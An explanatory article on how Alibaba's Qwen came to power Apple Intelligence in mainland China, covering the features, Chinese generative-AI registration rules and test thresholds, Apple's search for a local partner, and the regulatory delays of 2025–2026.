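# Alibaba's Qwen in Apple Intelligence in China: the 2026 partnership and how it came about

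## What Apple Intelligence and Qwen are

Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features built into the operating systems of Apple's phones, tablets and computers. Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. On 31 October 2026 the two companies announced that Qwen would work inside Apple Intelligence for users in mainland China, where Apple had not yet officially offered any of these features. Developers could try the combination from 4 November, and everyone else with a suitable iPhone was to get it in December with the iOS 27.3 update. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) gives Alibaba's account of the deal, and China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) gives Apple's. Apple sent developers a third test version of the update on 1 December,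 with the public release still due that month, according to *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026), a report on the Sina news portal (新浪网).

### What the features do

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly making that prediction, a fragment of a word at a time. Its parameters are numbers that store what it has learned. A model with more parameters can usually do harder work but needs more memory and computing power.

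Apple builds such models, and related ones that make and edit images, into ordinary functions of the phone, so there is no single Apple Intelligence app. Writing Tools can proofread, rewrite or shorten a selected paragraph in an email. The Photos app finds a picture from a description in everyday words, and its Clean Up tool can remove a stranger from the background. Live Translation works during phone calls. Visual Intelligence answers questions about what the camera sees, such as a restaurant front, and Genmoji turns a typed description into a new emoji. Apple's support site lists about forty features, many of them small, such as summarizing a long stack of notifications or suggesting a reply to an email.

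The features need a fairly recent device, which for iPhones means an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a later model. The AI models take up to 8 GB of storage, or up to 14 GB on some better-equipped devices.

Apple has released Apple Intelligence in two waves, and the difference matters for China. The first reached American iPhones with iOS 18.1 in October 2024, as Apple (2024) had announced that September, and Apple added to it over the next two years. The second came with iOS 27 and centres on Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant that Apple (2026) introduced on 8 June 2026. The older Siri mostly answers the question it is asked, while Siri AI can also search a user's messages, emails and photos for the answer, take account of what is on the screen, and carry out actions across several apps. Developers got Siri AI on the day it was introduced. Apple's list of announcements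 dates the public release to 14 September and the addition of more languages to 26 October.

China is getting some of the first wave of Apple Intelligence features. The November test version leaves out Siri AI and the other features Apple presented in June, according to *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report that the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) published the day the test opened. Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) put the gap between the American launch and the Chinese trial at almost two years, but it is slightly more than two years when counted from October 2024.

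Apple held Siri AI back from China and, at first, from iPhones and iPads in the European Union (*WWDC26*, 2026). European users still got the rest of the second wave, including the new photo editing tools, but Chinese users got none of it.

### Where a request goes outside China

Outside China, Apple Intelligence can handle a request on the phone, on servers that run Apple's larger models, or by passing it to another company's model.

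Apple calls its own models Apple Foundation Models. The third generation, released in 2026, consists of five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two of them are on-device models, which are small enough to run on the phone. The basic one has 3 billion parameters, and a more powerful one runs only on certain newer devices, including the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro. Running a model on the phone is the simplest way to protect privacy, because no server receives the user's text or photos, but small models are less capable. According to *千问补课苹果AI*, by the technology column 零态LT (2026), 3 billion parameters are enough for everyday tasks but too few for difficult Chinese, long texts and conversations of many turns. The column gives no test results for this, but Apple's use of server models also suggests that the phone can't handle every task.

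Those server models run on a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that while the system handles a request, it does not store the user's personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. With an ordinary cloud service, users have only the operator's promise not to keep or look at their data.

Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own servers until 2026, when Apple extended the design to another company's machines. Of the three server models in the new generation, two, including one for images, run on Apple's chips. The third and largest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Server capacity is limited, so Apple caps daily use of some features that rely on it.

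The last destination is a model that Apple neither built nor controls. Apple's software has a slot for this, an outside-model extension, and since 2024 the model in it has been ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Apple had talked of adding others, Google's Gemini among them, but 9to5Mac noted in 2026 that this had never happened. (Google's part in building Apple's own models is a separate arrangement.)

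Apple's promise about Private Cloud Compute does not extend to ChatGPT. According to Apple's December 2025 notice, *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI receives the request and any attached photo or document, together with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on an approximate location. If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train its models on the material and may store it only if the law requires it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply instead, and these can allow both storage and training.

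### How the choice is made

Apple's software, not the user, normally chooses whether a task runs on the phone or on Private Cloud Compute. 零态LT describes the arrangement in terms of difficulty, with light work staying on the phone, harder work going to Private Cloud Compute and the hardest going to ChatGPT. That is a fair first approximation, but the kind of task also matters. Apple lists image generation, some photo editing and Siri AI among the features that use server models, and some of what these features do would not seem hard to a user. Even the hardest tasks go to ChatGPT only if the user has turned on the extension, which is off by default.

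With the older Siri, software first checks whether the user has asked for ChatGPT by name, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem". If so, the request goes straight to ChatGPT. If not, the software estimates whether ChatGPT might be useful, and if so, Siri asks the user whether to send the request. Users can turn this confirmation off, but OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* says that with the "Ask ChatGPT" shortcut on version 26 of the software, a prompt still appears before any photo or file leaves the device.

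In Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the user decides when to use ChatGPT. Pressing Compose in Writing Tools has ChatGPT draft text, and pressing Ask in Visual Intelligence sends it what the camera sees.

Siri AI users probably have less reason to use ChatGPT, because Siri AI can search the web and compose an answer itself, which was a large part of what the older Siri relied on ChatGPT for. This makes an outside model less necessary abroad. Siri AI users cannot turn the confirmation off, and OpenAI tells them to ask for ChatGPT explicitly. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch* showed that they can also hold a finger on the text field in the new Siri app and pick ChatGPT from a menu. Chinese users will have the older Siri, so the outside model should matter to them about as much as ChatGPT did to Americans in 2024.

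### Alibaba and Qwen

In China, Apple Intelligence uses Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, became known for online shopping and later grew into a large seller of cloud computing. It first called its models Tongyi Qianwen and now uses the shorter 千问, or Qwen in English. The name refers to several things that are easy to confuse.

Some Qwen models are open-weight: Alibaba publishes their parameters, and anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. In June 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3, then its leading model, for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on Apple chips (AppleInsider, *Alibaba announces upgraded Qwen3 AI model compatible with Apple platforms*). A developer can adapt an open-weight model to Apple's chips without any decision by Apple, so the release was weak evidence that Apple Intelligence would soon launch in China. 9to5Mac's *Apple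 Intelligence could be about to launch in China* treated it as a strong sign, but the Chinese test version was still more than a year away.

Alibaba also runs Qwen models on its own servers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. The Apple partnership relies on these hosted models for the cloud part, while Apple's on-device models do the basic work on a Chinese iPhone. According to *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article on the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), the deal does not tie Apple to one version. Several Qwen models share the work, and newer ones will replace them over time. The site attributes this to unnamed sources, and neither company's statement, as reported, names a version. If the report is right, no single Qwen model's test scores describe what iPhone users get.

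Finally, Qwen is a chatbot app, Alibaba's counterpart to the ChatGPT app. Its popularity is the easiest part of Qwen's standing to measure. 零态LT, drawing on figures from the business database Tianyancha, gave these numbers of monthly users for June 2026:

| App | Company | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 129 million |

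Qwen had less than half as many users as Doubao and not many more than DeepSeek. The column placed Qwen's reputation lower still among the general public, who remembered DeepSeek's cheap and capable model of early 2025, but said open-source developers thought well of it. These views on reputation are one columnist's impression. The user counts are firmer, but they measure how many people open an app, which depends on advertising and habit as well as on the quality of the model.

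The competition had not eased when Apple made its announcement. On 2 November, when TechNode published *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026), the same news feed carried new AI releases from SenseTime, the DeepSeek team and the delivery company Meituan.

### Why ChatGPT and Google are missing

Apple offers the ChatGPT extension only where OpenAI's service is available, which excludes mainland China. 9to5Mac wrote that ChatGPT was banned there and that the government had in effect forced Apple to find a Chinese partner.

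Google's absence from China also leaves a gap in image search. In other countries, Apple Intelligence uses Google to search the web with a picture instead of words, but eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn't Supposed to)* pointed out that China's ban on Google services rules this out. The Chinese version uses the search company Baidu instead. Google's role in Apple's newest models is another difficulty, since the largest of them runs in Google's data centres.

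An American company's AI model can run on a phone in China if the regulator has registered the service. The service that China's internet regulator registered in July 2026 was Apple's own, filed by an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai, and ifanr reports that the on-device models in the Chinese version are Apple Foundation Models that Apple adapted for the mainland. Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* states the rule more broadly, saying that generative AI services in China must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies. That is too broad if it is read as a ban on all foreign models.

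Until the December release, access to Apple Intelligence depends more on where a device was bought and where its owner's Apple Account is registered than on where the device is used. According to Apple's support site, the features do not work on any device bought in mainland China, even when it is used abroad. On a device bought elsewhere, they are unavailable only when the device is in the mainland and its owner's Apple Account is also registered there. A visitor from Paris with a French phone and account could therefore use Apple Intelligence in Shanghai.

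## What Chinese law requires of an AI service on a phone

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, registers AI services built into phones, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses the phones to connect to Chinese networks. Most of the AI-specific rules concern registration.

### The Interim Measures

The main rules are the Interim Measures, which the CAC, MIIT and five other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an unofficial English translation. The Measures were still the legal basis when the CAC registered Apple Intelligence in 2026, according to Caixin's *Apple智能等7款手机端侧模型完成备案 阿里千问将集成至国行苹果终端* (2026).

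The Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that only develops a model or uses one internally. A company that supplies its model to other companies' software through a programming interface also counts as a provider. Apple offers the features to users and Alibaba's models answer some of the requests, so both appear to be providers. The Measures do not specify how they should divide the responsibility. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that China's slightly older rules on "deep synthesis", a legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, similarly require both the company running the application and the company supplying the model to file.

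Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also forbids violent, obscene, and "fake and harmful" material. Some of these categories are fairly clear, but others, such as harm to the nation's image, leave a lot to officials' judgement, so a company can't tell from the text alone what is allowed.

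The provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for whatever the model generates, even though a user's request prompted it. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service.

Officials first apply the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. Apple faced this risk in 2026, when it briefly switched on Apple Intelligence in China by mistake. The Shanghai lawyer You Yunting warned that even an accidental release could count as offering an unregistered service, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without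 approval*.

### Who has to register

Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", so The Next Web overstated the rule when it wrote that every generative AI model needs registration before users can have it. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, by the lawyers 李 and 徐, quotes the official definition of these services. It lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, and also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take particular actions.

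A tool that shortens an email does not obviously fit that description, so a phone maker could perhaps argue that some of its features need no registration. There is little sign that the large makers have tried this, since Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Samsung were all on the July 2026 list.

### How registration works

The Chinese term, 备案, literally means putting something on file. In practice officials test the service and can turn it down. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure:

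1. The company reports to the internet regulator's office in its province and collects the form.
2. It assesses its own service, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. It submits the form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff followed in annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company makes changes and submits again.
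5. The provincial office sends the application up to the CAC, which repeats the review and the technical evaluation. The CAC then either issues a registration number or makes the company start again.

Some of the test accounts have the company's content filter switched on and others have it off, so officials can see what the model produces by itself and how much the filter catches.

Neither the guide nor the Interim Measures sets a time limit for the decision, so a company can have everything ready and still not know when it will be allowed to launch.

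A service that only calls a model someone else has already registered can use a lighter procedure, called 登记, which requires no safety assessment report. Apple's service went through the full procedure. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed the full procedure and 46 applications or functions completed the lighter one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). By the end of March 2025, a total of 346 services had completed the full procedure, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

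### What the tests measure

The pass marks come from a technical document, TC260-003, rather than from the Interim Measures. This document is *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), or "basic security requirements for generative AI services", by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed it and took effect on 1 November 2025; the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is its English translation. Both documents list Alibaba's cloud company as a drafting organisation, but not Apple.

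Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and largely repeat what Article 4 forbids. Another nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A piece of training data or an answer passes if it contains none of these risks.

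| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% pass |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

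The company draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must pass both when people check them and when software does. For training data, the 2025 standard requires a separate sample for each type, such as text or images. Before this sampling, the company must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

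The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health.

Suppose a company's model gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 test questions (93%) and refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%). Both results pass. But the model also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), which is too many. The 2025 standard's method requires every result to pass, so the model fails on output safety as a whole.

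The company then loosens the filter. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, or 4%, but the model now refuses only 282, or 94%, of the questions it should refuse, so it fails again. To pass, it must refuse at least 285 of those questions and no more than 15 of the questions it should answer. Making the model more or less cautious across the board may never be enough, since it has to distinguish the two kinds of question.

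A failed test at this stage does not necessarily end the application. TC260-003 lets a company report that it meets only part of the requirements, provided it explains why. The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment, and the manager in charge of its legal part must sign the report.

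The 2025 standard is less strict in its wording than its predecessor. It keeps the 90% mark for answers in its main text but moves the other figures in the table to an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. Its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it was unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The figures are still the obvious target for a company waiting on the CAC's decision.

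### Labels and personal data

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated content such as images and video, including pictures made with a phone maker's own image tools. The CAC's more detailed labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text and audio. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, where the content could mislead people, a visible one.

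In the AGORA translation, the Measures require a provider to keep users' requests confidential, collect no personal information it does not need, and respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. They forbid a provider from passing users' requests to others *illegally*, so Apple may send a request to Alibaba if it has a lawful basis.

A company that trains on users' requests has further obligations under the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard. It must have a record that the user agreed, and it must tell users prominently that it collects their input for training. It must also offer an easy way to opt out, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

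The standard also requires a provider to tell users what personal information the service collects and why, and to summarize the models it uses. It only recommends that the provider publish which foundation model the service is built on.

### Why a model on the phone still counts

The Interim Measures apply when a company offers generated content to the public, wherever the computing takes place. They make no exception for a model that runs entirely on the phone, which can produce forbidden text without sending a request to a server.

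Officials also have less control over a model once it is on millions of phones. A company can correct a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but a phone may go months without an update. *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), from the research institute 赛迪研究院, says on-device models protect privacy well but bring new security problems.

Unlike TC260-003, the 2025 standard has a section on such models. Users must activate the service through an official channel the first time. The phone must check generated content with tools such as a keyword list, and must update that list regularly when the phone is online. The maker must fix security flaws promptly and keep reminding users who have put off a major update.

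The phone must also keep safety logs and be able to either upload them or export them locally. The standard does not specify what a log contains or who may receive it. A detailed log could undo part of the privacy benefit of an on-device model.

According to 李 (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, the CAC's July 2026 notice was the first to name on-device phone services as a separate group, and it tied each service to a particular phone brand.

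### Does the law ban foreign models?

The Interim Measures have no rule about a model's nationality, so the requirement for locally licensed models that Techlicious described is not in the text. Article 7 requires foundation models to come from "lawful sources" but does not require them to be Chinese. Article 23 makes foreign investment in AI services subject to the usual investment laws, which suggests that the Measures do not exclude foreigners altogether. Article 20 lets the CAC have services offered from abroad blocked if they break Chinese rules.

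The nearest thing to a ban on foreign models was a clause in TC260's 2024 document that required a company building its service on someone else's foundation model to choose one already registered with the Chinese authorities. The clause ruled out any unregistered model, whether American or Chinese, but did not apply to a company using its own model. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

In practice, regulators have been less neutral. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms. Device makers that used an already approved Chinese model could expect a "simple and straightforward approval process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024), which summarised the interview. heise's *Apple Intelligence in China* added that the CAC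 was preparing an approval process for foreign models, which suggests that the law does not ban them.

This claim comes from one unnamed official and describes how the CAC intended to treat applicants, not a written rule. It is still believable, because a regulator with no deadline can make one route much slower than another without changing any law. Apple eventually registered a service of its own, but it had a Chinese partner by then, so its case doesn't show whether a foreign company could succeed alone.

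### The network access permit

MIIT's permit is much older than generative AI. A phone maker needs one for each phone model that will connect to China's public networks. The permit is meant to ensure that the equipment meets national technical and safety standards and works properly with those networks.

The permit and CAC registration are separate requirements, so Apple could have a registered AI service and still have to wait for MIIT before offering it on a particular iPhone. The permits reportedly had to cover the Alibaba models that Apple was adding. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that clearance on 14 October.

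## How Apple came to choose Alibaba, 2024 to February 2025

Apple began testing AI models from leading Chinese developers in 2023, before it announced Apple Intelligence. By February 2025 it had chosen Alibaba as its main partner in China. Almost everything known about the search comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The main exception is a public remark by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, on 13 February 2025.

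### Talks with Baidu

Baidu was the first candidate the press named. Chinese iPhones already used its search engine in place of Google, and it had its own large language model, Ernie. On 22 March 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had held initial talks about using Baidu's generative AI in its devices in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple in Talks to Use Baidu AI in Chinese iPhones, WSJ Says* (2024). The Journal's unnamed sources said Apple wanted a local partner because Chinese regulators had to vet every AI model.

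Other outlets soon disagreed about whether the talks had produced a deal. On 25 March the Shanghai outlet China Star Market, also citing anonymous sources, reported that Apple had picked Baidu for the iPhone 16, the Mac and iOS 18, and that it had also talked to Alibaba and an AI company linked to Tsinghua University. Baidu declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple to install Baidu AI on its iPhone 16 and other products*. Huang (2024) reported that day in *Baidu and Apple join hands* that a Baidu insider had confirmed only the talks. On 26 March, people familiar with Apple's operations told China Daily that there was no agreement, according to Ma (2024) in *Apple and Baidu yet to reach an AI cooperation agreement*.

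The China Star Market story was probably premature. In June the Journal reported that Apple had talked with Baidu, Alibaba and the Beijing startup Baichuan AI, but had no deal with any of them. MacRumors' *Apple Seeks AI Partner for Apple Intelligence in China* (2024) summarised that article. Apple had also looked into getting its own model approved and found that regulators were unlikely to do so. China had not yet approved any AI product developed abroad.

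In November 2024, two people told the Financial Times that Apple was still considering using its own models while it talked to Chinese companies, according to 9to5Mac's *China tries to exert control over Apple Intelligence launch there*. Apple declined to comment. In the same article, a senior CAC official warned foreign companies that approval would be slow without a local partner.

### What went wrong with Baidu

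By then Apple had apparently chosen Baidu. In December 2024 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that engineers from the two companies were hurrying to adapt Baidu's models for a launch in 2025. It cited two people familiar with the situation. One of them, who had direct knowledge of the project, said the models had trouble understanding prompts and accurately answering common requests from iPhone users.

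AppleInsider gave an example from the report. If a user asked for a restaurant recommendation, Baidu's model would answer from its training data, but Apple wanted the answer to reflect where the user was and what else they were doing. A model can't use a person's location unless the phone supplies it, so part of the problem may have been connecting the model to the phone rather than the model itself.

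The companies also disagreed about privacy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Facing Hurdles in Adapting Baidu AI Models for China* reported that Baidu wanted to save and analyse the AI requests that iPhone users made, and that Apple's policies did not allow this. AppleInsider speculated that Baidu wanted the data to improve its model's poor answers.

According to the same report, Baidu's most advanced model, Ernie 4.0, would be the foundation for Apple's generative AI features in China, and Siri would use Baidu's models too. The companies were preparing a small version of Ernie to run on the phone and a larger one for the cloud. Apple had to pay Baidu a fee for the model and cover the cost of adapting it, whereas it paid OpenAI nothing for ChatGPT.

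The 9to5Mac headline *Baidu confirmed as China Apple Intelligence model provider, but privacy concerns mount* overstated the evidence. The claim came from unnamed sources cited by The Information, not from Apple or Baidu.

### Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek

On 19 December 2024, Reuters reported that Apple was also talking to Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, about putting their models into Chinese iPhones. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the talks, which were at a very early stage, according to Business Standard's *Apple in talks with Tencent, ByteDance to roll out AI features* (2024).

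The fullest account of the search came on 11 February 2025, when The Information reported that Apple had begun working with Alibaba. The long extract in Gruber (2025), a post on the blog Daring Fireball, gives the number of people behind each claim:

| Claim | Who told The Information |
|---|---|
| Apple was working with Alibaba on AI features for China | One person with direct knowledge of the decision |
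| The two companies had submitted the features to the CAC for approval | The same person |
| Apple began testing Chinese models in 2023 and chose Baidu as its main partner in 2024 | Two people |
| After Baidu fell short, Apple assessed models from Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek | Two people with direct knowledge |
| Apple passed over DeepSeek because its team lacked the manpower and experience to support so large a customer | One of those two |

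At first, only one person was the source for the claim that Apple had turned to Alibaba. Baidu did not immediately respond when Fortune (2025) asked for comment, and neither Apple nor Alibaba immediately responded to Reuters, according to Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*.

The explanation for rejecting DeepSeek also came from one person, and it was that the company had too few staff to support Apple, not that its model was poor. The Bamboo Works commentary *Apple's AI gamble in China* argued that Apple's reluctance to use DeepSeek could prove a strategic mistake in a fast-moving market. The commentary may be right about the technology, but a better model would not have solved the staffing problem.

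There is less evidence about why Apple did not choose Tencent or ByteDance. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) mentions their disputes with Apple over App Store commission. It does not give these disputes as the reason Apple rejected them, and it seems to mention a similar disagreement with Alibaba.

### Tsai's confirmation

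Shortly after midnight on 13 February, Chinese time, Caixin also reported that Apple and Alibaba had teamed up, citing its own sources familiar with the matter. Three sources said it was still unclear whether Apple would work with only one company.

Later that day Tsai confirmed the partnership at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Carmona (2025) reports in *Alibaba's AI technology to power Apple's iPhone services in China* that he was speaking in an interview with the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. Tsai said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies before choosing Alibaba. "They want to use our AI to power their phones," he added, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China*.

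This confirmed, at least from Alibaba's side, that Apple had chosen Alibaba. Investors had already bid up Alibaba's shares on the earlier report. It was still unclear what Alibaba's technology would do on the phone. Morningstar analyst Chelsey Lam pointed out in Zhou's *Alibaba pairs with Apple to develop AI features for China iPhones* that the commercial terms were also unknown.

Apple itself did not confirm the partnership at the time. That spring, heise online's *Apple Intelligence for China* still called Alibaba the likely partner.

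Baidu had lost the main role but kept some of the work. The Information reported on 13 February that Apple was still working with Baidu as a hedge. According to TechNode (2025), Baidu was developing AI search for text and images and helping to improve the Chinese version of Siri. Apple's agreements with Chinese model suppliers were not exclusive, which reduced the risk of depending on any one of them.

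### The design reported in February 2025

Bloomberg described the planned system on 14 February 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. Apple had teams in China and the United States adapting its features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). The phone would run Apple's own on-device models with a layer of Alibaba's software on top, whereas under the earlier plan with Baidu it would have run a small version of a Chinese model.

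If a user asked the phone to rewrite a paragraph, Apple's model would write the new version and Alibaba's software would check it against the government's requirements. The software could filter or change anything forbidden before the user saw the text. MacRumors added that the user would not know this had happened.

If prohibited content reached users, Alibaba would ask Apple, at the government's direction, to change the underlying model, according to Li (2025), in *Apple Intelligence Could be Available in China in May*. This would be slower than using the layer to deal with individual answers, but it would affect every answer the model gave afterwards.

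Baidu's main role was Visual Intelligence. It was less clear who would replace ChatGPT in Siri. Li's summary of the Bloomberg report suggested Baidu, while heise online named Alibaba as a possible replacement and also described a role for Baidu in Siri. Both accounts were tentative, so Apple may not have decided yet.

The plan also needed a substitute for Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Bloomberg reported that Apple might use GCBD, a state-affiliated company in Guizhou province that already ran Apple's iCloud storage service for mainland users. Apple hoped to launch as early as May 2025, and only on devices sold in China.

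With Alibaba's layer, Apple could keep its own models on the phone, as it had hoped to in 2024, while a Chinese company was responsible for checking their output. This fits what the CAC official had told the Financial Times, though no source at the time gave it as Apple's reason for the design.

### Explanations for the choice

Tsai said that Apple needed a local partner to provide AI services in China, according to *Alibaba teams up with Apple to roll out AI features for iPhones* (Fan, 2025). This explains why Apple chose a Chinese company, but not why it chose Alibaba rather than Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance or DeepSeek. Journalists and commentators have offered several reasons for that choice.

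The best supported reason is the quality of Alibaba's models. People close to the deal told Zhou that Apple was impressed by Qwen's strength and its "cutting edge" capabilities. They had an interest in saying so if they worked for Alibaba, which also owns Zhou's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article disclosed. But there was some outside evidence that Qwen was strong. Alibaba's latest Qwen model had scored higher than DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama in various tests, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised by Mobile World Live.

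Apple also seems to have cared about quality, since The Information's sources said Baidu's work had fallen below Apple's standards. But it is unclear how much Qwen's lead over its other rivals mattered. If Alibaba's main task was to check the output of Apple's models, general test scores were a poor guide to how well it would do this. They would matter more if Qwen also replaced ChatGPT.

A second reported motive was the large amount of personal data Alibaba held on people's shopping and payment habits. The Information wrote that Apple chose Alibaba partly for this reason, according to Business Recorder. Such data could help Alibaba train models and offer more personalised services. This explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's theory because it came from reporting on the decision, but neither company confirmed it at the time.

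The design that Bloomberg reported three days later, as MacRumors and Li summarised it, did not include any use of Alibaba's purchase records for personalisation, although such records could improve a restaurant recommendation. Apple had also just refused to let Baidu keep iPhone users' requests. That dispute was about giving a partner new data, not using data it already held, but it shows that Apple was unlikely to accept every form of personalisation a partner proposed.

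The claim that Apple chose Alibaba for its cloud capacity is mostly guesswork. Bamboo Works thought it logical for Apple to use Alibaba's cloud infrastructure and gain access to its many consumers. Code Mala Tang's blog post *Why Apple Chose Alibaba* also pointed to cloud scalability and compliance with local rules. These are sensible things for Apple to want, but neither commentary cites anyone who knew of the decision. The February design counts slightly against the claim, because Apple was considering GCBD, not Alibaba, for the heavier computing.

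零态LT argued in a July 2026 column that Apple chose Qwen because Alibaba was not a competitor, and that Alibaba was the safest partner rather than the best one. The column also said Alibaba was eager to cooperate because it badly needed to reach more consumers. It cites no source for Apple's thinking, and its evidence that Alibaba needed users comes from June 2026, more than a year after Apple chose Alibaba.

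Alibaba had no phone to compete with the iPhone, but neither did DeepSeek, so the lack of rivalry would not have set Alibaba apart from every other candidate. The one reported reason Apple rejected DeepSeek was that its team was too small and inexperienced. Alibaba had a large organisation as well as a strong model, which may have been enough to put it ahead of DeepSeek, but that does not explain why Apple preferred it to Tencent or ByteDance.

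## Why the launch was delayed, February 2025 to June 2026

In February 2025, Apple hoped to bring Apple Intelligence to China as early as that May. It legally needed approval from China's internet regulator, the CAC, which did not grant it until July 2026, as Tate reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026). The best-documented reason the CAC took about 17 months is the trade dispute between China and the United States, though this explains the delay in 2025 better than the delay in 2026.

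### The application stalls in Beijing

One source told The Information that Apple and Alibaba had submitted features to the CAC by 11 February 2025. The New York Times supported this in May, reporting that Apple had asked Chinese regulators that year to approve the features. ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025) reproduces the Times article.

Language support probably did not cause the delay. Apple Intelligence had supported simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, since iOS 18.4, as AppleInsider noted that June.

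Relations between the United States and China got much worse while the application was pending. President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025. Apple won exemptions from some of them and a 90-day pause followed, but the dispute was escalating again by early June, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.6 Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed by U.S.-China Trade Tensions*.

On 4 June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the applications had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. According to Reuters' *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*, Apple and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the report, and Reuters could not immediately reach the CAC. The Financial Times, as quoted by 9to5Mac, referred to "multiple AI products" that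 the two companies had developed together and submitted that year.

The sources did not explain how the trade dispute was slowing the review. iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China* suggested that China might have been withholding approval as a bargaining chip, or simply examining American companies more closely. One person told the Financial Times that all reviews of US-related deals were taking longer, especially in important areas such as AI, which supports the second explanation.

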